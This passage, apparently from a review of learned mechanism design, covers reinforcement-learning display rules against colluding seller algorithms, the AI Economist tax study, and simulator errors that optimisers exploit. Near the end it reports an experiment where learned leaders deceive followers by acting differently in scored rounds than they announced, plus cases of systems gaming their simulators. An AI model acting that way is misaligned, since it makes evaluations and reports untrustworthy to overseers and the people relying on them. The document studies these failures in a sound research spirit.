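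If the platform knows the sellers' cost, a good rule in theory is to set a constant price ceiling just above that cost. A seller that charges more than the ceiling sells nothing. Below the ceiling, each seller earns more by raising its price, because the ceiling is lower than the competitive price. Both sellers therefore charge the ceiling price and stay on the page, and consumer surplus is close to its maximum. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning could find an equally good rule without the theory.

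The simulated market had two sellers with a cost of 1.0 and five possible prices: 0.95, 1.2375, 1.525, 1.8125 and 2.1. The platform trained for 50 million rounds, and for each rule it tried, the sellers learned for 50,000 rounds before 30 rounds of scoring. Both kinds of learned rule displayed both sellers and brought their prices down to 1.2375, the lowest price above cost. Consumer surplus was about 0.94, the most possible in this market without sellers losing money. A rule that shows one seller could reach at most 0.77 at the same price, so part of the advantage over the hand-designed rules comes from showing two products.

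The training method also mattered. When the platform and the sellers learned at the same time and the platform collected rewards in every round, its rules did no better than the dynamic hand-designed rule. Training also mostly failed when the platform made a new random decision each time the same prices came up. The sellers then couldn't tell which prices would keep them on the page, and the resulting rules beat none of the hand-designed rules.

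Brero and colleagues also trained the platform "in the wild", without access to the sellers' learning tables, and got similar results. The method still worked when they replaced consumer surplus with a score that required only prices and the number of sellers shown, and when sellers restarted their exploration at random moments. But the training was no shorter, and its 50 million rounds would take about 95 years if sellers changed their prices once a minute. A real platform could use this approach only with far fewer trials or after doing most of the learning in simulation.

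The scoring procedure also makes the learned rules look somewhat better than they are. Brero and colleagues report in their preprint that the sellers were still choosing random prices about 60% of the time after 50,000 rounds, so they set exploration to zero while scoring each rule. Each seller had therefore learned against a rival whose prices were mostly random, which makes a scheme of punishments hard to discover. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs did not settle while they still had a 14% chance of choosing a random price. The hand-designed rules, by contrast, were tested on sellers that had finished learning and had had every chance to collude. This difference matters little for the constant ceiling, which leaves sellers only one profitable price, but the price-dependent rule could leave room for collusion that the short simulations missed.

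### When the sellers' costs change

A ceiling just above cost works only while the cost stays the same. Brero and colleagues took rules trained at a cost of 1.0 and tested them on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. The constant ceiling gave consumers no surplus. Any price low enough to be displayed was now below cost, so the sellers charged more and the platform hid them both.

| Seller's cost | Lowest price above cost | Surplus if both charge it and appear | Surplus under the constant ceiling |
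|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.2375 | 0.94 | about 0.94 |
| 1.38 | 1.525 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.67 | 1.8125 | 0.41 | 0 |

The third column, which follows from the logit formulas, shows that a well-chosen rule could still have helped consumers a lot at the higher costs.

The researchers then changed the training so that each scoring round had a 40% chance of using random prices instead of the sellers' own. A rule that hid every seller at high prices now lost reward in the random-price rounds, while a rule that showed every seller had no influence on their behaviour in the other rounds. The price-dependent rules became much less restrictive and performed far better at the new costs, and they still restrained collusion at the original cost. Even with this training, the constant ceiling performed very badly at the new costs, because no single ceiling suits both those and the original cost.

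A rule that compares the two prices can show a seller who charges 1.8125 if the rival charges the same, and hide that seller if the rival charges less. When sellers have a cost of 1.0, a seller who drops to 1.525 raises its profit for the round from 0.329 to 0.457, because the rival disappears from the page. Sellers with a cost of 1.67 would lose money at 1.525, so they keep charging 1.8125 and buyers can still choose between them. The platform doesn't need to know the cost, because the cost already determines whether sellers are willing to undercut.

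Random prices are a crude substitute for sellers with different costs. They teach the rule to tolerate high prices even when no cost would justify them, and the 40% rate isn't based on how often costs change. Varying the cost during training would be more direct.

### A cost the platform cannot see

In their October 2026 study, Gerstgrasser and colleagues did this in the 15-price display market described earlier, where the sellers' cost is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.5 and the platform does not know which. The sellers learned until their preferred prices were stable, which avoids the earlier problem of scoring sellers who were still exploring. In each of 25 training runs, the platform tried 10,000 rules, each at both costs.

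The researchers compared the learned rules with three alternatives. The first is the best fixed cap, 1.55. The second, a tuned hand-designed rule, sets the cap at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below 1.3143 or above 1.55. They chose these two limits by testing all 120 possible pairs, including pairs of equal limits, which amount to fixed caps. The third is the best of 10,000 rules drawn at random. The table gives consumer surplus in simulations not used for training or selection.

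| Rule | Cost 1.0 | Cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Tuned hand-designed rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Random search | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Learned rules, mean | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% on average but fell short of the tuned rule by 0.038, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). The mean and the median differ because five of the 25 runs went badly, scoring between 0.538 and 0.579. The other 20 beat the cap, and six reached 0.755, better than the tuned rule. A company could train many rules and keep the one that did best in separate tests. The rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues picked this way was one of those six. A company that could train only one rule would do better on average with the tuned rule.

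The fixed cap is weak because it has to be high enough for the high-cost sellers. A cap below 1.5 would remove them from the page, so the best cap is the first price above 1.5, and low-cost sellers charge it too. A seller with a cost of 1.0 who cut its price from 1.55 to 1.471 would gain less than 0.001 in that round, so it has almost no incentive to charge less than the cap. A platform that knew the cost could set the cap one step above it each time and average 0.870. Without knowing the cost, the best learned rule closes about half of the gap between 0.643 and 0.870.

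Random search did worse than the simplest rule in the comparison. For most pairs of prices, the platform can show both sellers, the cheaper one or neither, so there are about 7 × 10⁵¹ possible rules, and the search drew only 10,000. It also tested each rule in only one simulation per cost, so the winner may have been partly lucky. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran only one such search, and we can infer little from its failure about simpler searches that start from a sensible rule and improve it.

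### How the best learned rule works

Under the best learned rule, low-cost sellers ended at 1.3143 in all 25 test simulations and high-cost sellers at 1.55, always with both on display. The tuned rule leads to the same two outcomes when it works, and its logic is easier to follow:

- If both prices are at or below 1.3143, both sellers appear.
- If both are above 1.55, neither appears.
- Otherwise, only the cheaper seller appears, or both if their prices are equal.

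Suppose both sellers have a cost of 1.0 and charge 1.55. A seller who undercuts by one step is the only one shown on the page, and the same is true at the next two prices down.

| Price both charge | Profit of each | Profit of a seller who cuts by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.550 | 0.254 | 0.421 |
| 1.471 | 0.222 | 0.361 |
| 1.393 | 0.188 | 0.295 |
| 1.314 | 0.152 | 0.133 |

At 1.314, a seller no longer gains by undercutting its rival, because the rival stays on the page even if undercut. A further cut would attract some extra buyers, but the lower price would lose more than they brought in. Raising the price doesn't pay off either, because the platform would then hide the seller. When the cost is 1.5, prices stay at 1.55, because a seller would make a loss at the next price down and be hidden at any higher price.

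This table covers a single round, but the sellers also care about later rounds. Under the tuned rule, low-cost sellers reached a price of 1.314 in 20 of the 25 tests. In two others they stopped at 1.471, and in three they stayed at 1.55, even though each could have raised its profit for the round by two-thirds by cutting its price. These five tests account for the whole difference between the tuned rule's average and the best learned rule's 0.755.

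### Why the advantage may depend on Q-learning

The two rules make the same decision whenever the sellers' prices are equal, and differ at only 35 of the 105 possible pairs of unequal prices. The differences can therefore matter only while the sellers are still experimenting, before they settle on equal prices. During that time, the differences change which prices look profitable and steer the Q-learning programs more reliably towards 1.314. Sellers who went straight to 1.314 and 1.55 would give the two rules identical scores. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the learned rule would keep its advantage against other learning algorithms.

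The tuned rule also depends partly on the sellers' use of Q-learning. Suppose its lower limit were 1.079, the first price above the low cost, instead of 1.314. If sellers considered only the current round, the logit formulas would give just two stable outcomes at a cost of 1.0, with both sellers charging either 1.079 or 1.157. Consumer surplus would be at least 1.02, compared with 0.867 at 1.314, and nothing would change at the high cost. The researchers included the 1.079 limit among the 120 settings they tried, but 1.314 did better, so the Q-learning sellers evidently did not settle on the prices that the one-round calculation predicts.

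A likely reason is that fiercer competition makes collusion more attractive. At 1.079 each seller earns 0.039 per round, compared with 0.254 at 1.55, so a return to competition severely punishes anyone who undercuts. A less strict rule lets sellers earn more when they compete, which gives them less reason to collude. How strict the rule should be depends on how patient the sellers are and how well they coordinate, and the best setting for Q-learning programs could be too lenient for sellers who never collude.

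Two other assumptions favour strict rules. One is that sellers cannot leave this market, however little they earn. With a cost of 1.5 and no display rule, each seller would earn 0.150 per round under ordinary competition. At a price of 1.55, each earns 0.023. If one seller left, consumer surplus would fall from 0.643 to 0.488, and if both left, to zero.

Both studies also give the two sellers the same cost. Suppose instead that one has a cost of 1.0 and the other 1.5. Under the tuned rule, the first can charge 1.471, which the second cannot match without a loss. The platform then hides the second seller, and consumer surplus is 0.557. The fixed cap of 1.55 would keep both sellers on the page and raise consumer surplus to at least 0.643, which would reverse the ranking of the two rules.

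## How learned rules are compared with hand-designed ones

The learned display rules beat a fixed price cap by 8.4% on average, but a tuned hand-designed rule did better than that average. Comparing them only with the fixed cap would have made reinforcement learning look like the best method.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison needs a stated objective, because rules tend to do best on the goals their designers had in mind. In the fee example, a fee of 1/2 maximizes the platform's revenue and a fee of zero maximizes total welfare, so scoring both by revenue would not show which designer did better work.

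It also helps to include a case simple enough that theory gives the best possible rule. If training doesn't find that rule, it probably can't be trusted on harder problems. Without such a case, researchers can show only that one rule beats another, and the learned rule can look good just because the hand-designed one is weak or contains a programming mistake.

The training settings for a learned rule and the parameters of a hand-designed one need equally careful tuning, because neglecting either favours the other. Rawat gives an example with two learning programs, one with a memory of past observations and one without, in a game with a very large number of players. The score is a deviation gain, so lower is better.

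| Learning rate | Program with memory | Program without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,316 | 1,824 |
| 0.001 | 60 | 153 |
| 0.01 | 797 | 87 |

The program with memory seems to win by 60 to 87. But the other program was still improving as the learning rate reached the highest value tested, so a higher rate might suit it better. Rawat therefore wants to test a wider range of learning rates before comparing the two programs at their best.

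The number of rules tried also affects the comparison, partly through luck. Suppose a designer tries 100 rules that are all equally good, with a true score of 100, and chance events in the simulation move each measured score with a standard deviation of 4. The best of the 100 will typically score about 110. A hand-designed rule of the same quality, tested once, would score about 100, so the designer would report a 10% gain that doesn't exist. Retesting the winner with fresh random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events, removes this error but not the real advantage of having tried more rules, so hand-designed rules should get a similar search budget.

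Reporting only the best checkpoint, a version of the rule saved partway through training, has a similar effect. In the market where buyers send messages, some runs found a fully efficient rule and then lost it, which the best checkpoint would not show. Reporting only the best run also hides how widely the results vary.

Average scores also leave out the guarantees that some hand-designed rules have. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of the field, describes one for a seller who offers a single item to a series of buyers. If the seller sets one well-chosen price, the average value of the item to whoever gets it is at least half the average of the highest value among the buyers. This holds for any distributions of the buyers' values, as long as the values are independent. Learned rules have no such guarantee, so the evidence for them covers only the markets where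 they have been tested.

### The economy of the AI Economist

The AI Economist meets some of these standards but not others. In its main version, four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid whose quarters hold wood, stone, both or neither. A worker uses one unit of each material to build a house, which earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Building takes 2.1 units of effort, each move or act of gathering takes 0.21, and each offer to trade takes 0.05.

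Suppose wood and stone sell for 5 coins a unit. The least skilled worker can earn 10 coins by selling one unit of each, which takes 0.1 units of effort, or 11.3 coins by building a house with them, which takes 2.1. The most skilled worker can buy the same materials, build a house and make a profit of 12.2 coins. In the simulation, workers with little skill learned on their own to gather materials and sell them to the best builder.

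A worker with C coins who has spent L units of effort gets a utility of (C^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − L, so each extra coin is worth slightly less than the one before. The tax brackets are those of the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin equal to $1,000. The planner sets the rates in steps of 5%, and each rate applies only to the part of a year's income that falls in its bracket.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two objectives. One multiplies total income by an index of equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Suppose four workers earn 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins. The index is 0.467, so the objective is 467. A flat tax of 20%, with the revenue shared equally, narrows every gap between incomes by a fifth and raises the index to 0.573. The tax improves the objective as long as it reduces total income by less than about 19%.

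The other objective is an average of the workers' utilities, each weighted in inverse proportion to that worker's money. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although it gives a worker with 100 coins four times the weight of one with 400.

### A test with a known answer

The main hand-designed rule in the comparison is a tax formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It balances the same two effects as the fee example. Suppose a government slightly raises the tax rate τ on income around some level z and shares out the proceeds:

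- Directly, everyone who earns more than z pays more. Each coin moved brings a benefit of 1 − G, where G is the value the government places on a coin in these people's hands, compared with a coin in the average person's.
- Indirectly, people who earn about z work less, and the government loses tax of a·e·τ/(1 − τ) for each coin it moves. Here a is larger when many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share of income that people keep rises by 1%.

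At the best rate the two are equal, which gives:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy that fits the formula's assumptions. A hundred workers choose their hours once, at wages from 1.24 to 159.1 coins an hour, and nobody trades. The disutility of working h hours is 0.0005 × h^3.5, which implies an elasticity of about 0.4 for every worker. The AI Economist learned nearly the same tax rates as the formula gives, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Welfare was much lower with no taxes or with taxes modelled on the US federal system.

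Five runs may be too few to detect a small difference, but the match in the rates themselves is good evidence that the training worked and the team programmed the formula correctly. It is weaker evidence about the trading economy, where workers must learn long sequences of actions and affect one another's incomes.

### Results in the trading economy

Nobody knows the best tax for the trading economy, so there the formula is only a competitor. These are the AI Economist's gains over it on the main map:

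| Workers | Weighted utility | Equality × total income |
|---|---|---|
| Four | over 8% | over 12% |
| Ten | over 2% | 8.6% |

Zheng and colleagues trained workers under each tax system, so every system faced workers who had adapted to it. They ran each case on the main map with ten random seeds and scored each run by its average over the last 3,000 episodes rather than its peak. They also tested four other ten-worker economies, with five seeds each, on maps split in two by water. The AI Economist had the highest average on both objectives in every economy, and all its leads were statistically significant except one, over the federal-style tax on one of the divided maps.

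The published error bars show standard errors, which measure uncertainty in the average across runs. The standard deviation between runs matters more to a designer who will train only one planner, and with ten runs it is about three times as large as the standard error.

An 8% gain in weighted utility also differs from an 8% rise in income. Suppose a worker gets 300 units of utility from money and loses 200 to effort, leaving 100. An 8% gain is then only 8 units, which is less than 3% of the utility from money.

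The ranking of the hand-designed taxes depended on the objective. The Saez tax always beat the federal-style tax on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times total income, especially with ten workers. As Zheng and colleagues noted in 2020, the Saez formula does not directly optimise equality times total income. Part of the planner's 12% gain may therefore come from having been trained on exactly that objective. The 8% gain comes from a fairer comparison, because the formula's weights also favour workers with low incomes.

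Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on how welfare is measured and because the simulation limits how workers can respond. For example, they can't hide income from the tax authority.

### Which elasticity the Saez tax should use

The Saez formula needs an elasticity, which has to be estimated for the trading economy. Zheng and colleagues did this in the usual way, by training workers under flat taxes at various rates and fitting a line to the results, and got about 0.87. They then ran the formula with a range of elasticities, using three seeds for each, and found that welfare was highest at about 3.

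If 1 − G is 0.6 and a is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 31% with an elasticity of 0.87 but only 12% with an elasticity of 3.

Either number can be defended. Economists advising a real government can't try many tax systems on a country and keep the best, so they would have to rely on something like the regression. Using an elasticity of 0.87 therefore tests the formula as it could be used in practice. But the planner learned from a billion steps of trial and error in the simulation, so it seems fair to tune the formula there too. Zheng and colleagues chose this second option, which favors the formula more, and searched for the best elasticity separately for each economy and objective.

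The team's 2020 version used the regression estimate, and in that version the AI Economist's advantage on equality times total income was 16% rather than 12%. The advantage may have shrunk partly because the team later tuned the formula better, but they also changed other settings, including the length of training.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 0.87 and 3 to trade. Only the most skilled worker earns enough to pay the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rises, this worker buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less. The formula omits these effects because it treats each person's response as independent, an assumption that *LLM Economist* also criticises. A higher elasticity partly compensates by lowering tax rates. However, the regression used the total income of all workers, which already reflects some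 of these effects. The search may therefore also have corrected for other problems, such as applying a single-period formula to ten tax years.

The formula has only one adjustable number, the elasticity, while the planner has all the weights of a neural network. A stronger baseline would be the best fixed set of seven rates. There are about 1.8 billion such sets, too many to try them all, but a program could start from a sensible one and keep any change that helps. The comparison also lacks the best flat tax, although the team had already trained workers under flat taxes for the regression. Without these baselines, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from searching for good rates by any method.

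In a simulated economy of up to 10,000 households, Mi and colleagues (2024) compared seven reinforcement-learning methods with a genetic algorithm, which improves rules by repeatedly altering and combining the best ones so far. According to Rawat, all seven led to higher welfare than the genetic algorithm. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a planner based on a language model outperformed the Saez tax in a simulation, but the choice of elasticity also matters for that comparison.

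### Workers who shift income between years

Some workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next, which works when the tax rate is lower on higher incomes. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the other would still pay 50.

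In this economy, the Saez formula mostly set lower rates on higher incomes, while the AI Economist's rates rose and fell as income increased. In the four-worker economy, the AI Economist's rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. Zheng and colleagues saw workers shift income under both systems, but not under the federal-style tax, whose rates rise with income.

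The more the workers avoided tax this way, the more revenue the AI Economist lost, though it still collected more than the other systems. The welfare results already include these losses, so they show that the learned tax did well despite the avoidance, but not that the planner had learned to stop it. Taxing each worker's average income over several years would remove the incentive, but the planner could only set rates for one year at a time. The results cover only workers who had trained with the planner, and taxpayers it had not trained with might find other ways to avoid tax.

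### The experiment with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on people in the United States, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games on the same map, with each person controlling one worker. Everyone was meant to play four games in random order, one each with no tax, the federal-style tax, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Players earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the games. Average pay was $11.26 for about half an hour.

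The team simplified the game for human players. It removed trading because none of the trading screens it tried was usable enough. Only building required effort, and the screen showed how many more houses would be worth building. People earned less than the simulated workers, so the team divided the bracket limits by three.

The learned tax was a fixed schedule, nicknamed Camelback for its shape. Zheng and colleagues picked it from several that had done at least as well as the hand-designed taxes in simulation, and tested it on people without retraining it. They ran the experiment in two batches and reported a different outcome for each.

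| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Games analysed | 51 of 57 | 60 of 68 |
| Outcome | Equality × total income | Weighted utility |
| Learned tax compared with no tax | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Compared with the federal-style tax | No clear difference | Significantly better |
| Compared with the Saez tax | No clear difference | Significantly better |

Encouragingly, rates from a simulation worked for people even though the players behaved quite differently from the simulated workers. For example, the players often blocked one another's way to wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. But the evidence that the learned tax is better than the Saez tax comes from one outcome in one batch, with at most 17 groups of players.

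The statistics have weaknesses too. In the first batch, the team compared results player by player, although all four players in a game share the same equality and total income. This counts each game four times, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The team also dropped the 14 games in which total income was below 1,000 coins, to exclude players who had connection problems or did not take part properly. If a tax discouraged players so much that they stopped building, dropping these games would have removed some of the evidence of that effect.

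The experiment's main limitation is its lack of trade. In the simulation, the Saez formula did badly partly because it does not account for how taxing the best builder reduces what others earn from selling materials. That effect can't occur without trade, so the experiment did not test the main explanation for the learned tax's advantage. It also tested only fixed rates, whereas the planner in the simulation could change them every year. The 2022 version of the paper does not include the experiment.

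### Is a small gain worth a rule that nobody can explain?

The learned taxes are hard to interpret. On the divided maps, they depended on who lived in the half with both wood and stone. When the two most skilled workers lived there, the planner trained to maximize equality times total income taxed income between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than income below 84 coins. When those workers lived in the other half, it taxed the higher range at higher rates than the lower one. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the economies are too complex to explain these rates intuitively.

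A platform with such a rule could not tell sellers why their commission had gone up, and its own staff would struggle to tell a clever rate from a mistake. Participants who don't understand a rule may respond to it differently from simulated ones who had millions of steps to learn it. Many designers would reasonably prefer the formula when the learned rule's gain is 2%, as it was for weighted utility in the ten-worker economy.

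One reply is that a learned rule can be useful even if nobody adopts it, because it can suggest a simpler one. A designer can also train a simple rule from the start. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) does this in a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic based on US data. The federal government decides how much to pay citizens, and the states decide how strict their health measures should be. Each rule scores every option with a weighted sum of inputs such as infection and vaccination rates, so people can see from the weights what drives a decision. In the simulation, these rules led to higher welfare, measured by deaths and economic output, than the policies governments had actually used.

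Readable weights can still be misleading, because when two inputs rise and fall together, training may put the weight on either one. Trott and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not hold in new situations. They also suggest limiting how often or how sharply a rule can change, which makes the rule easier to follow even for people who don't know the reasons behind it.

Simplifying a learned rule can also remove most of what learning gained. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tried planners that set taxes with a weighted sum and found that they did much worse than the Saez and federal-style taxes. They described the fixed Camelback schedule only as competitive with the Saez tax in simulation, whereas the full planner beat that tax by 16%. A designer who simplifies a learned rule therefore has to let participants adapt to the new version and measure its performance again.

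Findings from the simulation may be more useful than the learned tax rates. The finding that taxing the best builder lowers the incomes of those who sell materials is easy to explain and does not depend on a neural network. Adding this effect to the Saez formula would give the AI Economist a stronger competitor and might produce a tax that people can understand.

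## How an optimised rule exploits errors in its simulator

Most of the gains described so far were measured in simulation. A simulated market always differs from the real one, and a rule can score well either because it is good or because the simulator overstates its value. A program that searches for the highest score will find rules of both kinds, and a more thorough search finds rules whose value the simulator overstates by more.

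### Why the search ends where the errors are

If every rule's simulated value is within e of its true value, the rule with the highest simulated value is at most 2e worse than the best rule. This is because the simulator can overrate the chosen rule by at most e and underrate the best rule by at most e. For example, with e = 1, a rule worth 10 could score 9.0 while a rule worth 8.1 scores 9.1. A designer who chose the rule with the higher score would lose 1.9 in true value.

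An error that is the same for every rule does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. An error that is larger for some rules than for others can lead the designer to pick a worse rule. In the fee example, the designer's prediction is too high by f²/2. Among fees up to 0.1, the error is at most 0.005, so the designer can lose at most 0.01 compared with the best fee in that range. Across all fees from 0 to 1, the error averages 0.167, but the designer picks a fee of 1, where the error reaches its maximum of 0.5.

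A good average fit to the data is therefore weak evidence about the rule that a search will choose. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step, which a learning program can then repeat any number of times. Small errors also add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bound in their paper allows errors of one percentage point in the probabilities of what happens next to distort a rule's total value by up to a fifth of the largest possible total.

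### How lucky the winner is

Chance also inflates the winning score, as it did for the designer who tried 100 equally good rules. If the noise follows a bell curve, the winner's average lead over its true value grows slowly with the number of rules tried:

| Equally good rules tried | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.7 |
| 120 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

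The first three rows match the numbers of fixed caps, tuned rules and random rules that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried in their display market. Real rules also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality varies as much as the noise, about half of the lead is genuine.

Averaging 25 simulations per rule cuts the noise to a fifth but takes 25 times as much computation. A mistake in the simulator itself is the same in every run, so neither averaging nor retesting the winner with fresh seeds reduces it. If the errors from such mistakes vary from rule to rule as unpredictably as noise, the winning score among 10,000 rules will again include 3.85 standard deviations of error, and rerunning the simulator will reproduce that error every time. A learning program can do worse than random sampling because similar rules tend to have similar errors, so it can improve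 its score step by step by moving towards rules that the simulator overrates more.

### Where simulators go wrong

Some simulators leave out things that participants can do. Suppose the seller in the fee example can also sell outside the platform, at an extra cost of 0.2 per sale. In a simulator without this option, the best fee is 0.5, with predicted revenue of 0.125. At that fee, the real seller would make all its sales outside the platform, and the platform would earn nothing. A fee of 0.2 would have kept the seller and earned 0.08. Leaving out fake sales and false accounts causes the same problem. Waiving fees for newcomers may look generous and profitable in a simulation where nobody can register twice, but real sellers could keep opening new accounts to avoid the fees.

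*A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (2023) notes that several earlier ride-hailing simulators did not adequately model behaviour such as cancelling an order. A dispatch rule could exploit this gap by sending drivers from far away, because the simulator would still count every trip as completed. The simulator in *ProfiLLM* (2026), a study of ride-hailing dispatch, counts a trip only if the driver accepts it and neither the driver nor the passenger then cancels.

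Simulated participants may also adapt too slowly, perhaps because the designer shortened their learning to save computation. In the earlier example, a fee of 1 looked ideal because the seller had moved only halfway to its best price.

Mistakes about costs or demand can be just as damaging. For example, the display rule with a constant ceiling hid every seller when it was applied to sellers with higher costs. The data can even make a helpful action look harmful. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a food-delivery platform that paid couriers extra allowances at certain times of day. Because managers raised the allowances when they expected too few couriers, an ordinary model fitted to the records predicted that higher allowances would reduce the supply of couriers. The best policy according to the model was therefore to cancel all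 the allowances.

Suppose 100 couriers turn up on dry evenings, when the platform pays no allowance. On wet evenings only 60 would turn up without an allowance, but each yuan attracts 5 more, so the 4 yuan that managers pay brings the total to 80. In the records, there are 100 couriers when the allowance is zero and 80 when it is 4 yuan, so each yuan appears to drive 5 couriers away. Adding the weather to the records would not separate its effect from the allowance's, because the managers always paid the same allowance in the same weather. If the platform cancelled the allowances, the number of couriers on wet evenings would fall from 80 to 60.

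The score can also omit something the company values. In the simulator that Shi and colleagues built for Taobao, a ranking policy earns a reward of 1 for any purchase, whatever the price. Suppose 12% of customers would buy a product for 5 yuan and 10% would buy an alternative for 100 yuan. The cheaper product earns more reward on average, although it brings in 0.6 yuan per customer instead of 10. Because the reward ignores price, the simulator could not show whether a policy would reduce the value of goods sold. When Shi and colleagues tested their trained policy on the real site, that value rose by more than 2% compared with policies learned directly from the records.

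### Exploiting the way participants learn

A rule can also exploit a quirk of the algorithm that simulates the participants. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) studies a seller whose buyer uses a common type of learning algorithm, which nearly always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. Suppose the seller offers an item in each of 120 rounds and does not know whether the buyer values it at 0.25 or 0.5, which are equally likely. The best fixed price earns 30 on average. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 60 rounds and then charges 1.

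| Buyer's value | Total payoff after the free rounds | Loss per later purchase | Purchases at a price of 1 | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.75 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |

The average revenue is 40, a third more than with the best fixed price, because the buyer keeps paying far more than the item is worth until its earlier gains are gone. A person would take the free items and stop, leaving the seller with nothing. A standard check on the buyer's learning would not reveal this problem. Both buyers end with a total of zero and would have done no better by always buying or never buying, so they have no regret in the technical sense.

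With a more elaborate set of options, the seller can collect almost everything that the items are worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers. Its proof covers multiplicative weights, the method that Gerstgrasser and colleagues' simulated buyers use to choose their messages. The seller's strategy cannot work in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' market, because the platform's rule has no data on how long the buyers have been learning and so cannot offer generous terms early and harsh ones later. In the display market, some of the best learned rule's advantage may still come from the way Q-learning sellers explore.

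### A leader that behaved differently when scored

Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a small experiment to show what happens when a leader knows that its followers are still learning. The leader and one follower play five rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Leader | Follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
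|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1 | −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | −3 |
| Defects | Defects | −2 | −2 |

Each player remembers only the other's previous move, so the leader's rule consists of three decisions: what to do at the start, after the follower cooperates, and after the follower defects. In the response phase, the follower asks the leader for all three. It then plays using a network that was trained against all eight possible rules until its play was close to the best reply to each. Only the five rounds that follow count towards the leader's score.

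The researchers trained one group of leaders with an extra yes-or-no input that distinguished the follower's questions from the scored rounds, and another group without it. They ran 25 random seeds for each setting.

Every leader in the first group ended with −0.8 per round. The payoffs imply that these leaders defect in the first round and then copy the follower's previous move. The follower's best reply is to cooperate throughout, which gives it −7 in total, whereas any other plan gives it at most −8. The leader gets 0 in the first round and −1 in each of the other four. These terms favour the leader, but it does not deceive the follower, because it plays exactly the rule it announced.

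Every leader in the second group scored 0 per round, the highest payoff in the table. These leaders gave answers that persuaded the follower to cooperate, then defected in the scored rounds, so the follower lost 3 in each. The honest rule's three answers would be enough to persuade the follower, since a follower that believes them plans to cooperate whatever happens.

The leader would not score 0 outside the simulator, because a follower who knew that the leader would always defect would defect too, leaving the leader with −2 per round. The simulator therefore scores the dishonest rule 0.8 higher than the honest one, although its real value is 1.2 lower.

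One bit of information was enough to cause this, and a marketplace simulator could leak the same information less visibly. For example, sellers who are still learning try random prices, so a rule that takes recent price changes as input might detect the learning phase from its erratic prices. Gerstgrasser and colleagues store a deterministic rule's decisions in the display market to save computation. This also prevents the problem, because the rule then acts the same way in both phases.

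### The same pattern outside markets

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that found unexpected solutions, most of them from the researchers involved. In one, a program seems to have inferred the kind of information that the Prisoner's Dilemma leaders received as an input. The program applied forces to the joints of a simulated robot, which two other programs took turns to control. Its reward was the difference between the two programs' scores, which should have led it to find conditions that were hard for one but manageable for the other. Instead, it appeared to recognise which program was in control, and it pushed hard against one and made the task easy for the other. The researchers never fully established how it did this, but the two programs may have moved the robot differently enough to be told apart.

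In another case, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. This earned a high score in the imitation but was useless in the real game. The movements took the player into situations that were rare in the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong. The player also had access to the network's internal state, which made such movements easier to find. A pricing program could find the same kind of weakness in a model of customers fitted to a platform's records.

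### Varying the simulator

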